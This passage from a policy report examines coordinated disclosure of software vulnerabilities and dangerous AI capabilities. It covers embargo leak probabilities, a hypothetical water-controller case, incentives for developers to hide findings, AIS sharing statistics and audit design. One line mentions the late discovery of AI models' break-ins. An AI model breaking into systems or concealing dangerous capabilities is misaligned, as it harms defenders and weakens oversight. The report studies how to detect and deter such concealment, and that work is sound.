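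The score is also harsh because it counts a leak at any time before 24 April as a failure for every plant, even though a plant that installs the patch on 20 April is safe from a leak on 22 April. This makes waves look riskier than they are, since most of their risk comes after the patch is ready.

Leaks may also be correlated. Suppose the 150 recipients depend on 15 email suppliers, and a warning can leak only through a break-in at a supplier, which exposes the email of all 10 recipients it serves. If each supplier has a 1% chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one leak falls from 78% to 14%, although each leak is larger. A shared weakness that adds to the individual risks raises the chance of a leak instead. If the coordinator's own portal has a 5% chance of exposing the warning, the total chance rises from 10% to 14% with 10 recipients, but only from 78% to 79% with 150. Telling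 fewer people doesn't reduce the portal's risk, so the coordinator has to secure it separately.

Someone could also find the vulnerability without a leak, which is why CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. With a 10% monthly chance of independent discovery, every figure in the last column falls by about 15%. The ranking stays the same, but finishing the patch quickly matters more.

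### A leak on day 20

On 30 March, a technician at one of the maintenance companies forwards the warning to a customer who is not on the list. The customer asks about it in an online forum, naming the controller and mentioning that a fix is coming. The post doesn't mention LK-7 or explain how an attack would work. Larkspur and the coordinator were still right to limit the warning to 10 recipients, because the chance of a leak by day 20 was about 4%, compared with 49% if all 150 had known.

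The maintenance company sees the post at 09:00 but does not phone the coordinator until 15:00, two hours after the deadline. The coordinator immediately tells Larkspur, the manufacturer and the other recipients.

**Investigation.** CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* suggests asking what leaked, how it leaked and how to respond. The coordinator needs to know what leaked and decide on a response the same day, but can work out how it leaked later. The customer's copy has the same wording as the copy the coordinator sent to the maintenance company.

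A leak investigation should not assume from the start that a recipient is to blame. In 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported Dirty Frag, a serious flaw in the Linux operating system, under an embargo due to last until 12 May. On 7 May someone else published a way to exploit it. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, this was an accident involving a developer who had found a related flaw. An investigation that questioned only the people on Kim's list would have found nothing.

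**Early release of protective advice.** CERT/CC advises participants to be ready to end an embargo immediately and publish whatever advice they have. Even a partial leak can help an attacker, because knowing which component has a flaw may be enough to find it. The embargo clause has no rule for this situation, so the agreement needs another one:

> If any part of an embargoed report becomes public, the Coordinator shall decide within 12 hours whether to end the embargo on that part. If it ends the embargo, it shall publish the protective advice that the parties approved in the first week. The rest of the report stays under embargo.

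The participants in the Dirty Frag case had planned for this too. Kim's timeline, quoted in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, records an agreement to publish the exploit if a third party did so first. Kim then published a full account at the Linux maintainers' request. Two versions of Linux had patches and temporary protections by the next day, while those for several others were still in development, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*. Publishing the exploit was easier to justify there because a working attack was already public. In Larkspur's case only the controller's name is public, so the advice should omit the attack.

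At 22:00 the coordinator publishes the controller's name, some temporary precautions and the expected date of the patch. This confirms the rumour, which is a real drawback, but the post is specific and people are already replying to it. If it had been vague and the customer had deleted it within minutes, it might have been better to warn the other 140 utilities privately. The coordinator also stops notifying utilities in waves, since there is no longer any reason to make the small ones wait.

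The manufacturer shortens its testing and releases the patch on 4 April, five days early. It has to judge how much testing it can safely skip, because a faulty patch could itself stop a plant. The ban on publishing attack instructions would now end on 29 April, 30 days after the end of the embargo. The coordinator counts the 30 days from the patch instead, which extends the ban to 4 May.

Larkspur's capability is still secret, and its embargo continues until 8 June. By then 1,850 plants have the patch. Larkspur releases LK-7 with safeguards, and the parties publish a summary of what it can do. Waiting for the last 150 plants could take years, so the coordinator contacts their operators directly.

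### Suspension, expulsion and damages

The maintenance company looks after 120 plants, so cutting it off completely would punish its customers. A narrower suspension avoids this:

> While it investigates a leak, the Coordinator may stop sending a party new reports for up to 30 days. It shall still send the party any patch or advice needed for systems the party maintains.

The company's logs support its account. It reported late but hid nothing, and the earlier clause on leaks does not settle such a case. A 30-day suspension and a rule requiring a manager to approve any forwarding seem proportionate. If the company had deleted the email and denied sending it, the coordinator should have expelled it. CERT/CC recommends against punishing suspected leakers, but accepts that participants can choose whom to work with in future. Sometimes they have no choice, because if the manufacturer had leaked,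 for example, the coordinator would still have needed the manufacturer to write the patch.

Microsoft's experience suggests that the remedy companies use is loss of access. In 2012, Wee's *MAPP Update* announced that Microsoft had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. It also mentions tighter controls, but not damages. In 2025, after investigating whether a leak had led to attacks on its SharePoint software, Microsoft reduced early notice for companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). A rule like this doesn't require anyone to prove who leaked, but it also affects companies that kept their agreements.

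Larkspur could sue the maintenance company if the agreement makes the confidentiality clauses binding, but damages are a weak remedy for a leak because they cannot make the flaw secret again. If someone attacks a plant in April, Larkspur would have to show that the attacker learned of the flaw from the forum post. The largest losses would also fall on the plant and the people who drink its water, so Larkspur might recover little more than the cost of its own staff time.

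The parties could agree in advance on a fixed sum for damages, which US courts generally enforce if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. But a company that would owe $500,000 for a leak might consult its lawyers before telling the coordinator about it. It is better to reserve damages for deliberate leaks and concealment.

Damages are even harder to get from a government. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Tucker Act gives that consent for many contract claims, but Larkspur would need a binding contract signed by an official authorized to make it. Larger claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but usually can't order an agency to change its behaviour. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that the government may owe compensation when it discloses trade secrets it had promised to protect, but a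 weakness in another company's controller is probably not Larkspur's trade secret.

Expelling CISA would also be impractical, because it leads the response. The DHS Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee recommends raising violations with the appropriate level of management. If an agency commits the violation, the coordinator could also shorten the list of approved staff and ask the inspector general to investigate.

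### The biological scenario

In the 2024 proposal's other scenario, academic researchers find that a biological design tool can help create dangerous viruses. This scenario needs a different timetable because O'Brien and colleagues suppose that a much wider group could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months and might release it openly.

The coordinator sends the report to a working group led by the Department of Defense or the Department of Health and Human Services, and a government laboratory checks the finding. Agencies may ask the developer to limit the tool to people with an institutional affiliation and a reasonable use for it. The main remedy is better DNA screening. The working group can also explore using the tool to design vaccines.

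The 6-to-12-month estimate also applies outside biology. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within that period. The bigger difference between the two cases is how long the remedy takes. Larkspur's manufacturer needed less than a month, while Microsoft's team and its partners spent ten months on their screening patch. If each of 10 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking every 45 days, the chance of at least one leak over ten months is about 49%, compared with 10% in the water case.

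The coordinator should therefore start with the few specialists who can build the new screening. Most DNA synthesis companies can install the update without learning which tool prompted it. If the finding leaks, the coordinator would have little useful advice for the public, so it would ask the companies to check suspicious orders by hand until the update is ready.

The embargo plan also has to account for the possibility of a rival tool. If one appears after six months and the screening update takes ten, orders for dangerous designs could get past the old software for four months. The specialists should plan to release an interim update by the sixth month, even if it catches only some of those designs.

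## Checking whether an agreement works

A developer can sign the agreement, attend every meeting and still withhold its most worrying results. Outsiders would not notice, because the reports are secret, and the other parties might not notice either. How likely this is depends on what the developer gains or loses by sharing.

### The incentive to withhold

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a finding that the other could use. A developer that shares its finding loses 1, in staff time, reputation and advantage, and the other developer gains 3. The table shows what each ends up with.

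| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A withholds | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B shares, A gets 2 by sharing and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A loses 1 by sharing and nothing by withholding. Whatever B does, A does better by withholding, and the same is true for B. Both therefore withhold and get 0, when they could each have had 2 by sharing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a member that uses other members' reports without contributing a free-rider. Adding members does not remove the incentive to withhold. If six developers all share, each gets 14, but one that withholds while the others share gets 15.

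The coordinator can change this choice by releasing the reports only after both have arrived. A then gets 2 if both developers share and nothing if it withholds, so it should share.

This arrangement works only if the coordinator can recognise a real contribution. A could submit an old jailbreak and keep its new finding to itself. Suppose B shares, and the coordinator catches this kind of cheating with probability *d* and wrongly rejects an honest report with probability *f*. A's expected payoff is 3(1 − *f*) − 1 if it is honest and 3(1 − *d*) if it cheats, so A does better by being honest only if *d* − *f* is more than 1/3. A coordinator that wrongly rejects 10% of honest reports has to catch more than 43% of dishonest ones.

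Capability reports make this harder. If sharing costs 2 instead of 1, the gap between *d* and *f* has to be more than 2/3, and if it costs 3 or more, no amount of checking is enough. Sharing a report about an unreleased model is likely to have a high cost, and the report is also harder to verify because often only the finder has the model.

Repeated dealings help because a company that cheats can later lose access. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models firms that interact repeatedly while a monitor rates, with some mistakes, whether each has disclosed everything. It proves that sufficiently patient firms can sustain almost full sharing, although the scheme will sometimes punish honest members. Without a central monitor, three or more firms can get the same result by telling one another whom they suspect. The proof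 does not show how patient firms must be for a given accuracy of monitoring.

A company could still benefit from hiding one exceptional finding. If it would lose 10 units of value by revealing the finding and 2 units per round by losing access to shared information, it has to care about at least five more rounds for reporting to be worthwhile. A developer that expects the next year to decide the whole industry's future may not care about that many.

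Some organizations should also get access even if they contribute nothing. A water utility has no findings to offer, so a system of trading findings gives Larkspur no reason to warn it. Denying an urgent warning to a developer that has contributed nothing would mostly punish that developer's users. The coordinator should send emergency warnings to anyone who needs them and reserve extras, such as shared test sets, for contributors. Withholding only the extras is a weaker penalty than withholding warnings, but it is safer.

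A contribution rule may also fill the system with reports that nobody needs. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague mandates lead to "low-value noise", meaning reports without context or clear relevance to the recipient. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) recommends judging members by the quality of what they share. This is the right principle, but very few people can assess the quality of a report about a secret capability.

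### What the economics adds

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) describes a less obvious reason to withhold information. In its model, two firms decide how much to spend on security, and sharing lets each benefit from part of the other's spending. In the simplest version, if each firm would spend 10 alone and sharing passes on half the benefit of that spending, each spends 6.67, receives the equivalent of 3.33 from the other and is as secure as before.

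If one firm stops sharing, its partner has to go back to spending 10. The firm that stopped now receives the equivalent of 5 from its partner, so it needs to spend only 5. A firm gains by withholding, even though sharing has no direct cost, because its partner gets less help and so does more work, which the firm benefits from. If firms can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything.

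In other versions of the model, sharing always lowers firms' total costs but can make them more or less secure. A high volume of sharing is therefore weak evidence that security has improved.

Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for its partner's losses, minus a fixed amount equal to the losses expected under full sharing. If everyone behaves well, the payments cancel out on average. To set these charges, the sharing body would need to know how every firm's losses depend on what the others share. Nobody could calculate them for a dangerous capability, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the agreement.

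Gal-Or and Ghose are more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing encourages firms to spend more on security, and firms that compete closely benefit more from it. According to Naghizadeh and Liu, this result depends on customers trusting a firm that shares. AI developers might earn such trust too, but only if customers can find out which developers share.

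#### Making reporting compulsory

A legal duty to report does not solve the problem by itself. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, conclude that such a duty fails without audits, however large the penalty, if reporting costs a firm anything. A firm that reports pays the cost of disclosure for certain. One that conceals a breach pays that cost plus a penalty, but only if an audit catches it. Reporting therefore pays when the chance of an audit is at least

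disclosure cost ÷ (disclosure cost + penalty).

If disclosing a breach costs a firm as much as the penalty for hiding it, the chance of an audit has to be 50% to make firms report. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees, so a law covering all of them would require over 40,000 audits. A penalty nine times the disclosure cost would reduce the necessary chance to 10%. But auditors can't tell a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so heavy penalties also hurt honest firms.

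AI agreements are easier to check because few companies are involved. O'Brien and colleagues expected most early reports to come from five to ten companies, few enough for a coordinator to audit them all every year. The main difficulty is the cost of disclosure. If reporting delays a launch at a cost of $100 million, and expulsion from a voluntary agreement would cost the company $10 million, audits would have to catch 91% of concealed findings to deter concealment.

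The second model in Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015) suggests that firms required to report breaches spend too much on detecting them and too little on preventing them. This is a good reason to measure repairs as well as reports, although more detection would be welcome in AI, given how late Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins.

### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

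The US cybersecurity agency CISA has run a large sharing scheme, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), since 2016 under the 2015 cybersecurity law. Participants' computers exchange defensive measures and "indicators", which are technical signs of an attack such as a malicious internet address. Participation is free and voluntary, and CISA conceals who supplied each item. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

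| Year | Participants | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of items shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mostly because a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing in 2022. The number then seemed to recover, mostly because a private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024. That platform supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to everyone and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The total also adds the collections together, so it probably counts many items twice.

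Participation and volume were rising in 2019 and 2020, but the inspector general found that the information shared in those years was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or about $11 per item in 2023 and just over $1 per item in 2024. This apparent tenfold improvement came mostly from one new member.

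Nobody knows how many attacks AIS prevented. SANS points out that the inspector general's critical 2024 report relied mainly on counts of participants and indicators. For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, none of them federal agencies. The companies interviewed found AIS useful, but satisfied users are probably more likely to answer.

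The inspector general blames the decline partly on weak outreach. CISA officials also report that participants struggled to identify the indicators relevant to their sector, and that some agencies did not want to share information outside government. The decline happened even though AIS was free and offered the legal protections of the 2015 law, so clearer legal protection alone may not persuade companies to use Gold Eagle.

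A capability scheme would depend on a few contributors even more than AIS does, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If one of them stopped reporting, the coordinator might no longer get reports on a fifth of the field. The AIS volume figures are a poor benchmark for such a scheme, because an AIS participant can share thousands of indicators automatically, while one capability report may take a team several days.

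The programme's experience with classified material is also relevant to Hersman's fusion centre. In 2023, CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a few infrastructure companies. It shared none in 2024, after deciding that the benefits did not justify the cost. Intelligence that a hostile group wants a particular toxin is probably more valuable than a classified internet address, but the fusion centre would have to show that.

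### Sharing centres and disclosure deadlines

The evidence on sector sharing centres is older and thinner. In a 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, fewer than 10% of respondents said their company reported security incidents to a sharing centre, and about 48% said it told nobody. Some companies may have had no centre to report to, and the figures can't show how well a centre such as WaterISAC works today. But they are consistent with the theory, since reporting was voluntary and brought the sender little benefit.

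There is better evidence that publishing vulnerabilities makes software companies act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a vulnerability was public. For a hypothetical vendor with a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day, publication would raise that chance to about 5%, and the chance of a patch within 30 days from 45% to 79%. Vendors also responded more slowly when CERT had not published the vulnerability, which suggests that a respected coordinator adds some pressure of its own.

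Vulnerabilities can remain unpatched for weeks or months after publication. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% remained unpatched 30 days after disclosure. It also cites a study of 1,396 vulnerability reports on Python packages, in which about 41% of the fixes came after publication, with a median delay of two months.

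These findings support the 45-day embargo on software vulnerabilities but are of little use for capabilities, because there is often no vendor to press for a fix. We also can't infer from them whether utilities would meet the agreement's deadlines for replying to a warning, because nothing would become public if a utility missed one.

### Five measures and how they mislead

A coordinator could publish five figures every year, each with a second figure that makes it harder to manipulate.

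| Measure | How it can mislead | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from discovery to the first defender | The finder decides when it "discovered" the result, and one quick recipient can hide a long wait for the rest | Time from the test itself, and time until half the affected systems had protection |
| Share of reports that led to action | Finders may report only problems with easy fixes, and a meeting may count as action | The types of action, with a separate count of reports that have no known remedy |
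| Share of defenders that reported back | A reply is not a repair | The share of repairs that a scan or retest confirmed |
| Number of leaks | Zero may mean that nobody looked, or that hardly anyone received a warning | The number of recipients and how long they held each report |
| Findings that became public but never reached the coordinator | The finder may not have known about them, and well-kept secrets never appear | The results of an independent search |

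In Larkspur's case, the first measure would look excellent in an annual report because the controller's manufacturer heard within 26 hours, even though the plan made 30 large utilities wait a month. That delay was deliberate, so a slow figure isn't always bad. The third measure can also mislead, because maintainers acknowledged most of Anthropic's reports but patched few of the vulnerabilities.

The coordinator should publish the slowest case along with the median, because a median can hide a few very slow cases. In a study of publicly available attack code, cited in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's paper on vulnerability timelines, the median time until the code appeared was 2 days, but the mean was 91.

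Small numbers are a bigger problem for capability reports than for vulnerability reports. If 10 of 12 capability reports in a year led to action, the 95% confidence interval for the 83% rate would run from about 52% to 98%. One year of results therefore could not distinguish a scheme that works half the time from one that almost always works. The coordinator would need to combine several years of figures, or explain individual cases once their embargoes end.

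#### Estimating what nobody reported

The fifth measure comes closest to showing whether developers withhold findings, and the coordinator can improve it with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a developer reports 8 dangerous capabilities in a model. Outside testers with the same access find 6, 4 of which the developer also reported. The developer therefore reported two-thirds of what the testers found. If it also reported two-thirds of all the model's dangerous capabilities, the model has about 12, and about 4 went unreported.

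This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to find the obvious capabilities and miss the obscure ones. It also doesn't show whether a developer hid a result or never saw it. The difference doesn't matter to defenders, who got no warning either way, but an auditor needs to look at the developer's own records before accusing anyone.

### What outsiders can check

Journalists and researchers can check some things without access to secrets. They can ask whether the agreement's text is public, who has signed it, whether the coordinator has staff and a budget, and whether it has ever suspended anyone. After a public incident, they can ask whether and when the coordinator was warned. An answer such as "yes, 40 days earlier" reveals little that an attacker could use.

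*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) shows how little outsiders can learn even about public vulnerabilities. It examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Public records gave a disclosure date for 98% of them and evidence of when a patch appeared for 15.7%. None gave the date when the vendor first heard about the vulnerability, so outsiders could not calculate how quickly any vendor responded to a private report. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found only 42 vendor announcements with a clear timeline.

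The dates that do exist can be wrong. In 1,041 cases, the supposed date of exploitation fell on a day when a catalogue listed or imported a large batch of entries, so it recorded office work instead of an attack. One data-collection tool had also confused the publication of attack code with its use, which produced 40% of the exploitation dates in a first measurement. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could correct the error because each of their figures links to the record it came from. An agreement should require the same of the coordinator:

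> When an embargo ends, the Coordinator shall publish the dates of the test, the discovery, the report, the first and last private warnings, and the first available remedy. It shall keep the record that supports each date.

Publishing a hash of a report that is still secret can prove that the report existed on a certain day, but not that it was complete or that the developer didn't withhold other findings. Outsiders can therefore tell whether the coordinator is slow much more easily than whether a developer is withholding information.

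### What an audit could add

The 2015 cybersecurity law requires inspectors general from the intelligence community and six departments to report jointly to Congress every two years on how agencies share threat information. The latest joint report is the Department of Commerce OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). Without these reviews, the public would know far less about the decline of AIS.

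The Homeland Security review also shows how an audit can overlook whether an agreement works. The DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that CISA had met the law's requirements, although AIS had lost two-thirds of its participants. To test whether sharing was timely and adequate, the office examined 17 unclassified items from each year and found no problems. The report is inconsistent about whether the office chose these items at random, but even if it did, 17 good items are weak evidence. If 16% of all items were late or inadequate, a random sample of 17 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

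An auditor of a capability agreement should spend most of its time on what developers did not report. Suppose a developer has 200 unreported test results, 4 of which met a trigger. An auditor who examines 50 at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the 4. In the two-developer example, that chance would be enough to make honesty the better choice if sharing lowers a developer's payoff by 1, even if the auditor wrongly accused a third of honest developers. If sharing lowers the payoff by 2, it would be just enough, provided the auditor almost never wrongly accused an honest developer.

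> Each year, an independent auditor shall compare a random sample of each Developer's unreported test results with the triggers in the annexes, and check that the Developer ran every test this agreement requires. The auditor shall also compare the Coordinator's log with the records of a sample of Defenders. It shall publish the sample sizes, the number of required reports that parties did not send, and any deadlines they missed, without describing any capability.

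Checking that a developer ran the required tests closes a loophole, since a developer that skips a test has no results to report. Auditors could compare the testing schedule with records of computer use, which are harder to fabricate afterward than a written summary. They should also speak privately to testing staff, who know which results were disputed.

The outside auditors that developers have promised to hire under the White House Accord could do this work too. But an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has the same reasons to be lenient as a hired evaluator. It would be better for the coordinator to choose the auditor and pay it from a fee that all developers share. Someone else, such as an inspector general, would then have to audit the coordinator.

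Each auditor is another person who could leak information. Auditors can reduce this risk by reading test records on the developer's premises and taking away only their counts. They can test the rest of the system by sending an invented report at a time that only a few managers know in advance. If a mock warning about a water controller takes nine days to reach a utility, the parties learn about the delay without putting a real finding at risk.
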